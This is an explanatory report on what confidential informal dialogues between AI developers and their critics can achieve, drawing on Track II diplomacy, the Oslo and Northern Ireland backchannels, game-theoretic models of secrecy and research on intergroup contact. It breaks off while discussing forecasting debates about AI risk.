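# What confidential informal dialogues can achieve between AI developers and their critics

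## What confidential dialogues are and how to tell whether they worked

A confidential informal dialogue is a meeting in which people from opposed camps talk without formally representing anyone or publishing who said what. In late March 2026 the AI company Anthropic hosted about 15 Christian leaders at its headquarters for two days of private discussion on how its chatbot, Claude, should handle moral questions, as The Washington Post reported in *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026). Some guests wondered at first whether the company wanted political allies, though the four who spoke to the newspaper thought it was sincere. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, even people in the room were not always clear on what should happen next.

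The meeting may have taught both sides something, changed how Anthropic trains Claude, or made 15 potential critics a little gentler, but an outsider cannot tell which from the coverage. The same doubt applies to unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI researchers. It has also applied for decades to unofficial diplomacy, where most of the vocabulary for these dialogues comes from.

### Tracks and backchannels

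Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means unofficial policy talks between influential people from opposed sides, none of whom represents a government. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some officials take part in a personal capacity. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), officials in a Track 1.5 meeting can try out an idea and hear the other side's reaction before the idea enters the policy process. Track II participants usually know their government's position but aren't necessarily expected to defend it.

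The terms Track One and Track Two date from a week-long meeting on US-Soviet relations at the Esalen Institute in California in 1980, when Washington had halted cultural and educational exchanges over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Joseph Montville, then a Middle East specialist at the State Department, describes the meeting in *Track II Diplomacy*. When the organisers asked the 40 or so participants why they had come, he answered that his own work was Track One and theirs was Track Two. The term reached print in *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), an article in the magazine Foreign Policy. William Davidson was a psychiatrist, and the argument drew on psychology. Montville thought leaders need to look "strong, wary, and indomitable in the face of the enemy", which makes it hard for them to think aloud about compromise, but people without office can do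 it for them.

The label has caused trouble ever since. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Peter Jones regrets the word "diplomacy", because only people who officially represent a country are diplomats, and doubts that any definition can cover every case. Officials have also worried that participants would be mistaken for official representatives. Jones recounts in *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015) that George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, more than once had his department tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a Track II project.

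A backchannel is a secret line of communication between people authorised by the decision-makers on each side, used alongside or instead of open talks. Writers often use the word for any quiet conversation, and USIP notes that people also call Track 1.5 and Track II talks "back channel" diplomacy. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, distinguishes backchannels from Track II talks by mandate. Unlike Track II participants, backchannel negotiators can commit the side that sent them. Unofficial talks can become official, however. The Oslo process began as unofficial meetings between Israeli academics and people affiliated with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), under Norwegian sponsorship, and ended in an official agreement in 1993.

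Both states and organisations use backchannels. Pruitt (2008) defines them as secret communication between the leaders of opposing groups, including organisations, and gives labour disputes as one example. So the terms apply fairly well to companies. A campaigner who trades ideas with a company's researchers at a private workshop is taking part in something like Track II. If the chief executive sends a deputy to settle a boycott with the campaign's director, the two leaders are using a backchannel.

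### Who may repeat what

Most people who have attended a private policy meeting have come across the Chatham House Rule, published by the London institute Chatham House. Its formal version dates from 1927, according to *Chatham House Rule* by Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington. Participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it, the speaker's affiliation, or who attended.

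This is much looser than secrecy. After such a meeting, a union official could tell members that one AI developer expects to cut its testing time, so long as the official names neither the speaker nor the company. The protection works best when participants come from many organizations. If everyone knows that one company hosted the meeting, they can tell which company "a developer" refers to.

Chatham House offers an "off the record" setting for events where the Rule is not strict enough. Full secrecy goes further, since outsiders do not learn that the meeting took place. Chatham House writes the Rule into its members' code of conduct, so someone who breaks it mostly risks their standing, whereas a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract, and someone who breaks it risks a lawsuit.

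An NDA and the Chatham House Rule can also protect different things. The New York Times' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) reports that Anthropic had many participants in its wider series of meetings sign NDAs covering its unpublished research. Several of them have since talked to reporters under their own names. Under the Chatham House Rule, they could have shared the research, but without naming any participants.

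### Developers, critics and the missing treaty

In this report, an AI developer is a company that builds advanced AI models, including its leaders and staff. A critic is a person or group outside the company that publicly opposes or tries to change what it does, such as a campaign group, union, church, researcher or former employee. The term covers both a theologian who offers suggestions and someone who is suing the company, so a company that meets only the theologian can still say it talks to its critics.

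These meetings differ from diplomacy partly because the developer has more power than its critics. It picks the guests, provides the room, drafts the confidentiality terms and knows things about its models that the guests cannot check. Talks between countries can be unequal too. Slim (2010), in *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)*, describes an American team of seasoned former diplomats with access to the White House facing Iranians who were mostly academics with little experience of negotiating with Western diplomats. But no settlement could happen without Iran. A developer can usually carry on without its critics' consent, unless outside pressure (boycotts, lawsuits, legislation, press coverage or protest) makes it hard to refuse to change.

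The other difference is that a company can act on what it hears without a treaty. Anthropic's staff wrote Claude's "constitution", the 29,000-word document that guides the chatbot's behaviour, after consulting outside experts. They could add a guest's paragraph to it the morning after a meeting, without ratification or a counterpart's signature. For the same reason, they could delete the paragraph a month later without breaching any agreement.

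### From invitation to lasting decision

For a dialogue to change policy, a good deal has to go right in sequence.

1. Who gets an invitation? CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, from a research centre at the University of Ottawa, describes a field in which Western experts long convened elites and left out many others, notably women. Jones has a name for the underlying problem, the autonomy dilemma. Well-connected participants can carry ideas back to officials but tend to think alike, while independent ones think more freely and officials do not trust them.

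2. What do people say? If the guests recite their public positions, the privacy has bought nothing.

3. Do views change? Even when they do, participants go home to colleagues who were not there and who may take a softer view for weakness. This is the re-entry problem, the difficulty participants have in keeping or defending changed views once back among their own side.

4. Does the change reach a decision? Specialists call the passage of ideas from an unofficial dialogue to the people who make decisions transfer. Inside a company, a researcher who liked a proposal must still win over whoever sets product policy.

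5. Does the decision hold? Pruitt warns that heavy reliance on backchannels can produce flimsy agreements, with too narrow a base of support or with major issues left out, unless the negotiators take time to assemble a broad coalition.

If each of the five steps went well seven times in ten, independently of the others, about one dialogue in six would get through all of them. The figure is only an illustration, but it explains why a warm, honest, well-run meeting so often produces no result. A dialogue can also skip the third step, since a company may change its policy because the meeting showed how damaging refusal would be, without anyone having changed their mind about who was right.

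### Why success is hard to measure

Secret talks that fail tend to stay secret. Wanis-St. John could study Israeli-Palestinian backchannels only because negotiators on both sides were willing to discuss them afterwards. People who ran a successful channel have good reason to describe it, as Henry Kissinger did at length in his memoirs. People whose channel collapsed, or whose advice a company ignored, have less to gain from talking about it and may have signed a contract that limits what they can say. Any tally of known cases will therefore overstate how often such talks succeed.

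The people who organise dialogues also write most of the accounts of them. Slim's review of the US-Iran talks is one of the more careful accounts. It draws on the meeting reports and eleven interviews, some with former officials and outside experts, and Slim writes frankly about what went wrong. But Slim was an adviser at the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which paid for the dialogue and helped to run it. Slim also judged the results largely against the conveners' own objectives, and counted the dialogue's launch and six-year survival as "an achievement in itself". That may be fair, given how bad relations were, but almost any dialogue that kept meeting would pass the same test.

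*Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton, 2012) found that most studies of Track II describe a single initiative or a single conflict, and that practitioners share beliefs about when ideas reach politicians that nobody has yet validated. CIPS complains that many organisers never say what they are aiming for, which makes comparison harder. Funders may want value for money while others want an effect on the conflict, and *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* identifies this mismatch as one reason the field has no standard test.

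It is hard to tell whether talks caused an agreement, because both are more likely when relations are already improving. Talks can therefore get credit for agreements that would have happened anyway. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarising Rani's report on the Pugwash conferences of Cold War scientists, adds that there are few cases to compare and no prospect of a randomised trial. Kaye (2007), in *Talking to the Enemy*, judged unofficial security dialogues somewhat more effective in South Asia than in the Middle East, where stalled official talks between Arabs and Israelis held them back. We would expect this difference if official relations accounted for much of the dialogues' apparent effect.

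Çuhadar and Dayton's inventory gives a rough idea of how strong this bias is. They counted 79 Israeli-Palestinian Track II projects between 1992 and 2004: 10 before the Oslo agreement, 44 during the peace process and 25 after it broke down in 2000. The last two periods both saw roughly six projects a year, since the peace process lasted about seven years and the period after it only about four. But projects that aimed at a political outcome fell from 28 to 9, while those that aimed at building relationships stayed at 14. So the timing problem seems to be worst for talks meant to produce a decision, which are the ones whose influence on policy people most want to know about.

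Some dialogues do start when the two sides are on bad terms. The US-Iran group first met in December 2002, the year of George W. Bush's "axis of evil" speech, when the two governments had no diplomatic relations. Cases like that are better tests of whether dialogue works, because fewer other factors favored the same outcome. Talks between AI companies and their critics will rarely provide such a clear test. A company facing lawsuits and hostile bills already has reason both to meet its critics and to change its policies, so a policy change that follows a meeting may not be a result of it.

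### Three yardsticks

People often disagree about whether a dialogue worked because they are measuring different things. It helps to ask separately whether it improved understanding, whether it influenced policy, and whether the critics remained independent.

Understanding means that each side can describe the other's position, constraints and red lines in terms the other would accept as accurate. Friendly feeling is weak evidence of this, and joint work is stronger. For example, the Iranian participants at first resisted putting anything on paper, but in August 2005 the group approved a joint text setting out where the two governments disagreed and how they might begin to talk. Better understanding can also lower people's hopes. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013), a Princeton study that drew on interviews with 80 organisers and participants, notes that people sometimes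 leave Track II talks less confident of an agreement than when they arrived. If their pessimism is accurate, the talks succeeded in improving their understanding.

Influence on policy needs a stricter test, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the dialogue. A convincing case would show what the decision-makers planned before the meeting, what they did afterwards, and how the idea reached them from the dialogue. Jones writes that Track II talks "most certainly" helped to set the stage for the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers, but probably did not cause it. Helping to set the stage is a more believable claim than causing the deal, but it is harder to check.

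Dialogues between a company and its critics must be judged by whether the critics stay independent, a test that diplomatic dialogues seldom need. A company can co-opt critics by absorbing them into its processes, so that their opposition weakens while its policy changes little. The best tests for this are whether guests will still oppose the company in public on something it cares about, and whether they have taken its money or signed away the right to speak. A change of opinion does not prove co-optation. The New York Times reports that at least a few guests left Anthropic's meetings converted to the idea that Claude might be conscious, but they may simply have heard good arguments.

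How successful a dialogue seems also depends on when it is assessed. When Slim reviewed the US-Iran talks in 2009, they seemed to have had little influence on policy. The Iranian government had suspended all Track II activity two years earlier, and there were no official negotiations in which the ideas could be used. In November 2013 Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement, and Allen and colleagues found that people on both sides of the official negotiations had taken part in Track II talks, among them Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif. Assessments of Oslo, by contrast, became less favorable with time. In 1995 some practitioners claimed that their unofficial work had contributed to the success of the peace process, but by 2006, with the two sides fighting again, Wanis-St. John thought those claims unfounded or at best premature.

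## How secrecy changes what people say and promise

Secret talks in Norway produced an agreement between Israel and the PLO in about eight months, after official talks in Washington had failed to produce one in almost two years. Within three years the agreement was breaking down. Secrecy probably contributed to both results. People say more in private because fewer people can hold it against them, and for the same reason they find it easier to break promises they made there.

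### Why talk is freer behind closed doors

Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, retells a story from a NASA procurement officer. Talks over a contract had stalled, so the supplier's negotiator suggested a cup of coffee. In the hall, the official proposed going to his office instead and asked what it would take to reach agreement. With their colleagues no longer listening, they settled the same contract at a figure between their positions, which the supplier's negotiator thought he could sell to his own people.

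Secrecy probably changes what people say mainly by removing the audience. Negotiators whose voters or members are watching have to show loyalty, and the easiest way is to repeat the official position and list the other side's past offences. Jan Egeland, the Norwegian deputy foreign minister who helped to set up the Oslo talks, said that the parties in Washington seemed to spend almost all their time blaming one another, while those in Norway spent at least 90 per cent of their waking hours negotiating. Egeland was hardly neutral, and his figures are impressions, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), James Madison defended the closed doors of the 1787 Constitutional Convention by arguing that delegates who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to keep to their positions. The same entry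 describes Ellen Meade and David Stasavage's finding that publicity made expert advisers at central banks less willing to dissent, because they were concerned about their careers.

A negotiator's teammates are also an audience. In a large delegation, each group that benefits from the current position has a representative who will veto any concession that hurts it. A delegation of two can more easily decide what its side cares about most and trade away the rest.

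Private proposals are also easier to take back. A concession made in formal bargaining is usually hard to withdraw, so people are slow to make one, but in private they can suggest an idea and drop it if the other side shows no interest. Private talks can also show them which disagreements are real. Before the end of apartheid, the South African government insisted that any future system must keep capitalism and private property. In secret talks, the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, tried to assure the government that it did not oppose this, although the question was controversial among its own members. Similarly, an AI developer could ask a campaign group whether it would accept outside audits instead of a pause, without either side formally proposing anything.

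Deniability protects leaders if word of a meeting gets out. They can say that the report is wrong, that the meeting was about something else, or that the people who attended had no authority. This lets them talk to opponents they have publicly refused to meet.

### Posturing and private threats

Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, uses game theory to model how an audience affects negotiators. Suppose a union sends a negotiator to meet an AI company, and its members cannot be sure that the negotiator is on their side. If the members can watch the talks, a hard line is evidence of loyalty. A negotiator who thinks a moderate demand would serve them best may take the hard line anyway, to avoid looking disloyal. The company's negotiator may feel the same pressure from shareholders, so the talks can fail even when both sides would have preferred a deal. If the talks are private, the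 members see only the result, so the negotiator gains nothing by posturing.

Stasavage expected open bargaining to lead to more uncompromising positions, more polarised debate and more frequent breakdowns. But secrecy weakens accountability, because members cannot easily tell whether a poor deal was the best one available or whether their negotiator gave in too soon.

In the model in Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), a private threat can be as compelling as a public one. Public threats are usually considered more believable because a leader's domestic audience would punish them for backing down. But the leader who receives the threat also has a domestic audience, so a public threat makes it harder for that leader to give in. A private threat is less credible, but it lets the other side give in without humiliation. Kurizaki's example is the Alaska boundary dispute, which the United States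 and Britain settled in 1903. A campaign group could similarly warn a company in private that a boycott will start in a month, which would give the executives time to change the policy and present it as their own idea.

Studies comparing the credibility of public and private signals have mixed results. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. They found that private messages were a more precise channel than public statements, but material actions influenced policymakers' beliefs more than either. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment with 1,203 US citizens, found a small advantage for public threats. The documents seem the better guide to private diplomacy because they record officials dealing with real threats, which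 the survey's respondents do not do.

### Does privacy make people more selfish?

Many political theorists think an audience improves people, despite the problems described so far. Jon Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". People speaking in public can't easily admit that they want something for their own benefit, so they have to find a reason that others could accept. If they drop that reason when it stops suiting them, they look opportunistic. Some may even come to believe the reason they gave.

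The political theorist Simone Chambers worries that people in closed meetings can rely on "private reason", meaning arguments from special interests or sectarian values that would not persuade a wider public, as Tian (2025) summarises her argument in *On Secrecy*. An AI company might tell a children's charity in confidence that stricter age checks would lose it too many users. The company's reason is selfish, but it is useful for the charity to know. The danger is that the two then strike a bargain that suits them both at the expense of people who aren't there. Something like this seems to happen in trade. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, argues that private settlement talks give states the chance to strike deals that disadvantage others.

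Chambers argues that cameras encourage what she calls plebiscitary reasons, which are shallow or manipulative appeals to the crowd, so she doesn't simply favour openness. Her remedy for closed meetings is to include people with different views and interests.

The political scientist Daniel Naurin tested the civilising theory on business lobbyists, whom one would expect to show little public spirit in private. For *Deliberation behind closed doors*, he interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about invented scenarios and compared their answers with previously confidential lobbying letters. He reports in *Public deliberation — a contradiction in terms?* (2006) that industry lobbyists stressed selfish group interests more in public than in private. Even in the most secretive meetings, lobbyists succeeded by arguing rather than by exchanging threats and promises.

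This is probably because lobbyists have two audiences. In public, the firms they represent are listening and want to see a fight, while in private they face an official who needs good public reasons to justify a decision to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nina Eliasoph found a similar pattern among activists, who talked about justice and the common good in private but used more self-interested arguments in front of an audience.

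This weakens Chambers's worry but doesn't remove it. Naurin acknowledges that lobbyists and officials don't make decisions in their meetings, and that other political actors may behave differently. The lobbyists were also more public-spirited because they were talking to officials with a duty to the public, and there may be no such official in the room when a developer meets its critics. That is a reason to follow Chambers's advice about who attends.

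Opening the meeting to the public may not help much either, because the real conversation can move elsewhere. Margot Wallström, then a vice-president of the European Commission, said that after transparency reforms the important compromises in the EU's Council of Ministers took place over dinners and lunches. Naurin treated this as an untested hypothesis, though he noted reports that some Swedish municipalities had opened their committee meetings and then closed them again because discussion became too stiff. A company that livestreams its consultation with critics should expect much of the frank talk to happen in private, with fewer critics present.

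### One admission and one promise, with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. An AI company knows that its new model fails a safety test more often than outsiders realise. Admitting this to critics would benefit the company by 5 units, because they could help fix the problem. It would also harm the company by 10 units if the admission became public, or by 2 if it stayed in the room. The company would therefore lose 5 units overall by speaking in an open meeting and gain 3 in a perfectly secret one, so it speaks only if the meeting is secret.

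Real meetings leak. If the probability of a leak is *p*, the expected cost of speaking in private is

2(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 2 + 8*p*.

The company speaks only if this is less than 5, which means that *p*, the chance that anybody leaks, must be below 0.375. If 15 guests are equally likely to leak and decide independently, each must be less than about 3 per cent likely to do so. With five guests the limit is about 9 per cent. A company that invites a bigger group to show how open it is will therefore probably say less.

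Now suppose the company promises to delay the model until it has fixed the problem, and that breaking the promise would gain it 6 units. If the promise was public, breaking it would also lose the company 10 units, so the company keeps it. If the promise was private, the company would lose only 2 units by breaking it and come out 4 ahead. Critics who can work this out should not believe the private promise.

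Leaks help here because they expose the broken promise. The expected punishment is again 2 + 8*p*, which exceeds 6 only if *p* is above 0.5. With these numbers, no level of secrecy gets the critics both an admission and a kept promise. The company admits the problem but breaks its promises when *p* is below 0.375, keeps its promises but won't admit the problem when *p* is above 0.5, and does neither in between. A non-disclosure agreement lowers *p*, which makes admissions easier but weakens private promises, unless the agreement lets guests reveal that the company broke its word.

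The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the admission were worth 7 to the company, any *p* between 0.5 and 0.625 would produce both candour and a kept promise. Repeated meetings also help, since a company that needs the same critics next year may lose far more than 2 by breaking its promise to them. But the simplest solution is to admit problems in private and make promises in public. Elster recommended something similar for writing constitutions, with secret discussion in committee followed by open debate in the full assembly.

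### Oslo, 1993

Israel agreed to the official peace talks that began in 1991 on condition that the PLO stayed away. The Palestinian delegates therefore came from outside the PLO and at first had to negotiate as part of Jordan's delegation. A second set of talks opened in Norway in January 1993, and the Palestinians sent PLO officials to all 12 rounds. Israel sent two university professors to the first five rounds. They were in close touch with members of the government, which could have disowned them. Officials led the Israeli team for the other seven. The delegates travelled by roundabout routes and met in obscure places.

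Few people knew much about these meetings besides Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister, his foreign minister Shimon Peres, the PLO chairman Yasser Arafat, a handful of aides and the Norwegian hosts. The talks bypassed the negotiators in Washington, and the Israeli army had no part in them.

Secrecy kept the Oslo talks going through events that stopped the official ones. After Israel deported 415 Hamas activists in December 1992, the Palestinian delegates to the official talks in Washington stayed away until April, but the Oslo talks began in January and continued. Secrecy also let Israel negotiate with the PLO, which it did not yet recognise. The negotiators agreed on mutual recognition and a Declaration of Principles, which the two sides signed in Washington in September 1993.

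The declaration settled less than the ceremony suggested. It set a timetable for further talks and postponed the hardest questions, including Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and final borders. Opponents on both sides had years to organise before the talks reached them.

When the Israeli army's leaders joined the next negotiations, over withdrawal from Gaza and Jericho, they took a harder line. The Palestinian negotiator Hassan Asfour attributed this to the army's exclusion from Oslo. Uri Savir, who had led the Israeli officials in Norway, told Wanis-St. John that secrecy had detached the negotiators from public opinion: "you cannot prepare public opinion in the same way as in open diplomacy." Palestinians and Israelis each accused their own leaders of conceding too much. Hamas carried out suicide bombings, and settlers called Rabin a murderer and stepped up their attacks on Palestinians.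 In November 1995 an Israeli opposed to the peace process assassinated Rabin at a rally supporting it. Benjamin Netanyahu came to power the following year, and his government refused to carry out the interim agreement Rabin had signed.

### Why leaders go back to secret channels

Wanis-St. John argues that leaders use secret channels because these temporarily reduce four kinds of uncertainty. Leaders don't know what they will have to concede just to start talking, since open talks may mean recognising an enemy or dropping a precondition. They also don't know how people who want the talks to fail will react, what the other side would really settle for, or whether the effort will lead anywhere.

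But secret talks do not win over a leader's opponents. When the deal comes out, they learn about the concessions and their own exclusion on the same day, and they have good reason to suspect that more secret talks are under way. The leader must then either anger the people who had no say by carrying out the deal or lose the other side's trust by dropping it. As the opponents gain strength, open negotiation gets harder, so the leader goes back to secret talks and neglects persuading the public.

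Israel and the PLO followed this pattern closely. They reopened back channels almost immediately after Oslo and used them alongside open talks for five of the six agreements that led up to the 1995 interim agreement. Arafat and Peres used their summits as cover for a channel that ran for nine months. Mahmoud Abbas of the PLO and the Israeli minister Yossi Beilin also spent a year secretly drafting a nonbinding agreement on the questions that Oslo had put off. Their draft may have been the frankest text of the process. They finished it shortly before Rabin's assassination, after which neither side thought it feasible to reveal it.

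Secrecy seems only partly to blame for the collapse, and Wanis-St. John claims only that it partly explains the violence. Hamas and the settlers objected to the content of the agreements and would surely have fought an openly negotiated deal too. The open talks in Washington never produced a deal. His propositions that secrecy brings diminishing and eventually negative returns also come from a single conflict, in which there were many other reasons for negotiations to fail.

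His practical advice is more persuasive than the general theory. He wants leaders to rely on secrecy early, then reduce it as they build public support, and to carry out signed agreements quickly, before opponents can mobilise. The choice of negotiators also matters, because leaders send people they already trust. Corredor and Anderson (2024), in *Secrecy, Uncertainty, and Trust*, argue that this habit, combined with secrecy and uncertainty, regularly keeps women and their interests out of back-channel peace talks.

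### The British government and the IRA

Wanis-St. John suggests Northern Ireland as one of the cases for testing these ideas. Pruitt describes its best-known channel, a chain of intermediaries. Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), talked to John Hume, who led a moderate nationalist party. Hume talked to Irish officials, and they talked to British officials. The public knew about some of these conversations but didn't know that the people in the middle were carrying messages from one end to the other.

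At least two other channels were open in the same period. One had linked British intelligence to the republican leadership since the 1970s, through intermediaries in the city of Derry. By the early 1990s, those who knew about it included the prime minister, John Major, his Northern Ireland secretary, Patrick Mayhew, and Martin McGuinness on the republican side. The unionist parties, whose voters wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, did not know.

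The link let the two sides explore a settlement while they were still fighting. The contacts continued after IRA bombs killed two children in the English town of Warrington in March 1993. Adams and his colleagues kept up their fierce public language. On 1 November, Major told the House of Commons that sitting down to talk with Adams would turn his stomach. Later that month, The Observer revealed the channel.

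Deniability then became a problem for both sides. Mayhew published the government's record of the messages, and the republicans disputed it. The British said the IRA had sent a message asking for advice on how to end the conflict, and McGuinness denied having sent it. With no agreed record, outsiders had no good way to tell who was right. Unionists, who had heard the government rule out such talks, accused it of lying.

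The process survived, and the IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, broke it in February 1996 and restored it in July 1997. Unlike the Oslo agreement, the settlement came out of formal negotiations, held at Stormont in 1997 and 1998, which Sinn Féin and the largest unionist party both joined. According to Pruitt, British officials had also been talking to the unionist party's leaders, so the chain of contacts reached both communities before the final negotiations began. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic then approved the Good Friday Agreement in referendums. This fits Wanis-St. John's advice fairly well, although the British and Irish governments were also working together, an advantage that Israel and the PLO lacked.

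Some opponents still fought the result. The Democratic Unionist Party left the Stormont talks when Sinn Féin entered, campaigned against the agreement and overtook its unionist rival in 2003. It did not share power with Sinn Féin until 2007. Secrecy doesn't fully explain this, since the party was offered a seat and gave it up. On the republican side, people who thought their leaders had betrayed the cause formed the Real IRA, which bombed the town of Omagh in August 1998 and killed 29 people.

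## Whether private dialogue changes participants' minds

People can speak frankly in private without persuading anyone. When organisers claim that a dialogue changed minds, they may mean that participants agreed more by the end, understood the other side's reasons better, or trusted each other more. These don't always go together. Suppose a campaigner thinks an AI developer withholds its safety tests because the results are embarrassing. In a private meeting, the company's head of safety explains that some of the tests would show criminals how to misuse the model. The campaigner may understand the policy and like the head of safety, but still think independent auditors should see the results.

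Most measurements of how dialogue changes participants come from peace workshops and experiments on prejudice, and they mainly concern sympathy and trust. Researchers who study disputes about AI have looked more closely at agreement and found that argument produced very little of it.

### Kelman's workshops

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, spent decades bringing Israelis and Palestinians together for what he called problem-solving workshops. He built on the work of John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who had run similar meetings in London in the 1960s. *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, by Kelman and Cohen, says that the setting, agenda and ground rules all serve to make participants analyse the conflict.

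The organisers choose perhaps three to six people from each side who have political influence but don't speak for their governments, such as members of parliament, party activists, journalists, retired officers and scholars. Each team first meets the organisers alone to learn the rules and raise things its members would not say in front of the other side.

The two teams then spend two or three days together. Nobody may quote anyone afterwards, and the teams don't have to agree to anything. Participants talk to one another, not to the voters at home, and try to explain why the other side behaves as it does instead of arguing over blame. Both teams have equal standing in the discussion, even if one has more power outside it.

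Each side describes what it needs from any settlement and what it fears. The others may ask questions but not argue. The participants start looking for solutions that would satisfy both sides only after each side understands the other's concerns. They end by discussing what would stop people at home from accepting those solutions, and how each side could make acceptance easier for the other.

A developer and its critics could follow the same order. The company's staff might say they fear that a less careful rival will overtake them if they delay a model. The critics might fear that the company will use their attendance as advertising. They could then look for an arrangement that addresses both fears, such as a delay that rivals would match and a ban on mentioning the meeting in publicity.

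*Interactive Conflict Resolution* (Rouhana, 2000) treats trust in this design as a means to a productive discussion of the political issues, not as an end in itself. Rouhana, who had worked on these workshops with Kelman, also found that organisers used the word "workshop" for very different activities. Some tried to heal psychological wounds, some tried to reduce stereotypes, and others kept to the politics of the conflict. So nobody can really test whether "the workshop" works as a single method.

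### The re-entry problem

The more participants change at a workshop, the harder it is for them to be believed at home. Kelman wanted participants to form a coalition across the conflict but to keep it uneasy, because people who grew too close to the enemy would lose standing with their own side. The workshop that Kaufman describes in *Toward Innovative Solutions* ends by preparing participants to return to their communities.

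Confidentiality makes it harder for participants to bring a changed view back to their organizations. A campaigner who has seen reassuring evidence under a non-disclosure agreement can tell colleagues that there are good reasons for a softer line, but not what they are. A campaigner whom the company had simply charmed would say the same, so colleagues who can't tell the two apart will reasonably discount both. An executive may also spend two days hearing how a product hurts people, then return to colleagues who spent those days preparing its launch.

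The change may also have been shallower than it looked. In *Diplomacy Becomes Them*, Christiansen (2019) studied the Pugwash conferences and the Ottawa Dialogue between Indians and Pakistanis, after working with both for years. He argues that such meetings mostly suspend mistrust instead of building trust. At a Pugwash dinner in 2008, an Israeli ambassador asked for the water jug, and an Iranian diplomat asked whether he was sure, because it was heavy water, a substance Iran was producing despite international alarm. The table laughed, but their governments remained just as hostile. Christiansen also found that participants often repeated the political arguments that the meetings were supposed to get past.

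### Experiments on empathy and prejudice

Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), in *Track 2 Dialogues*, reviewed research on dialogue between groups in entrenched conflicts. Most projects seem to have improved how participants thought and felt about the other side, and those that concentrated on relationships usually increased empathy and trust. Researchers have less often checked whether participants' behaviour changed. Findings on whether the gains last are contradictory, and some suggest that the gains reverse after participants go home, especially if the conflict continues. Fisher and colleagues also note that few researchers have used randomised experiments, so some of the apparent gains may reflect who agrees to attend.

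The most encouraging result comes from Sri Lanka, where Malhotra and Liyanage (2005), in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, followed up people who had attended a four-day peace workshop. A year later, the participants showed more empathy towards the other ethnic group than two comparison groups did. They also gave more money to help its poor children, which is better evidence than a questionnaire because it cost them money. But someone could feel that empathy, give generously and still oppose the other group's political demands. After a later randomised experiment at the University of Colombo, USIP concluded that the programme may have had little effect on attitudes, partly because it was short.

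There is far more research on the "contact hypothesis", the idea that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice against them. *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) pooled 515 studies and concluded that contact typically reduces prejudice, and that the more rigorous studies show larger effects. *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2018) included only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day after it began, and 27 out of hundreds of studies qualified.

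These experiments support the theory less strongly than their average result suggests. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the average reduction was 0.39 standard deviations, which would leave the typical participant less prejudiced than about 65 per cent of the control group. But the larger studies tended to show smaller effects, as happens if researchers publish small studies only when the results look impressive. In three of the studies, the researchers had committed to a plan of analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick the most flattering result afterwards. The average effect in those three was 0.016 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

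One of the three studies enrolled Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria in 16 weeks of computer classes. Afterwards, men in the mixed classes were no less prejudiced than the others, but they discriminated less than men whose classmates all shared their religion. Three studies are too few to settle the question, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contact Interventions are Effective at Reducing Prejudice* draws a more favourable conclusion from 37 experimental papers.

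*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered* (Lowe, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Lowe finds that contact improves people's attitudes and behaviour towards those they have met more than towards the group as a whole. In an experiment in Iraq, for example, Christian footballers who had Muslim teammates became more willing to train with Muslims, but their behaviour towards Muslim strangers hardly changed.

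### Students, citizens and executives

None of the 27 experiments involved company executives or professional campaigners. Thirteen used college students, and none tested contact between racial or ethnic groups among people over 25.

The attitudes differ too. Prejudice against a religious group may rest on ignorance, which meeting a few of its members can remove. A campaigner's objection to an AI company usually rests on what the company does, and finding its researchers pleasant is no reason to drop that objection. Executives and campaigners also earn their living by defending their positions, and have usually heard the other side's main arguments. They would probably change their opinions less than students do.

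Trust may carry over better, since people tend to warm to those they spend time with, whatever their age or job. If Lowe's pattern holds, a campaigner who spends two days with three safety researchers will come to trust those researchers but not the company. That would be sensible, because the researchers can't make promises for the company. The risk is that the campaigner then criticizes the company less to spare the researchers.

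The average change in opinion also matters less among 15 influential people than in an experiment, because changing one person's mind can be enough if a leader listens to that person. For example, Western scientists at the Pugwash conferences helped persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous, and Soviet leaders listened to those colleagues.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

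The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice tested whether debate reduces disagreement about AI risk. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, debated threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group substantially changed the other's views over four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

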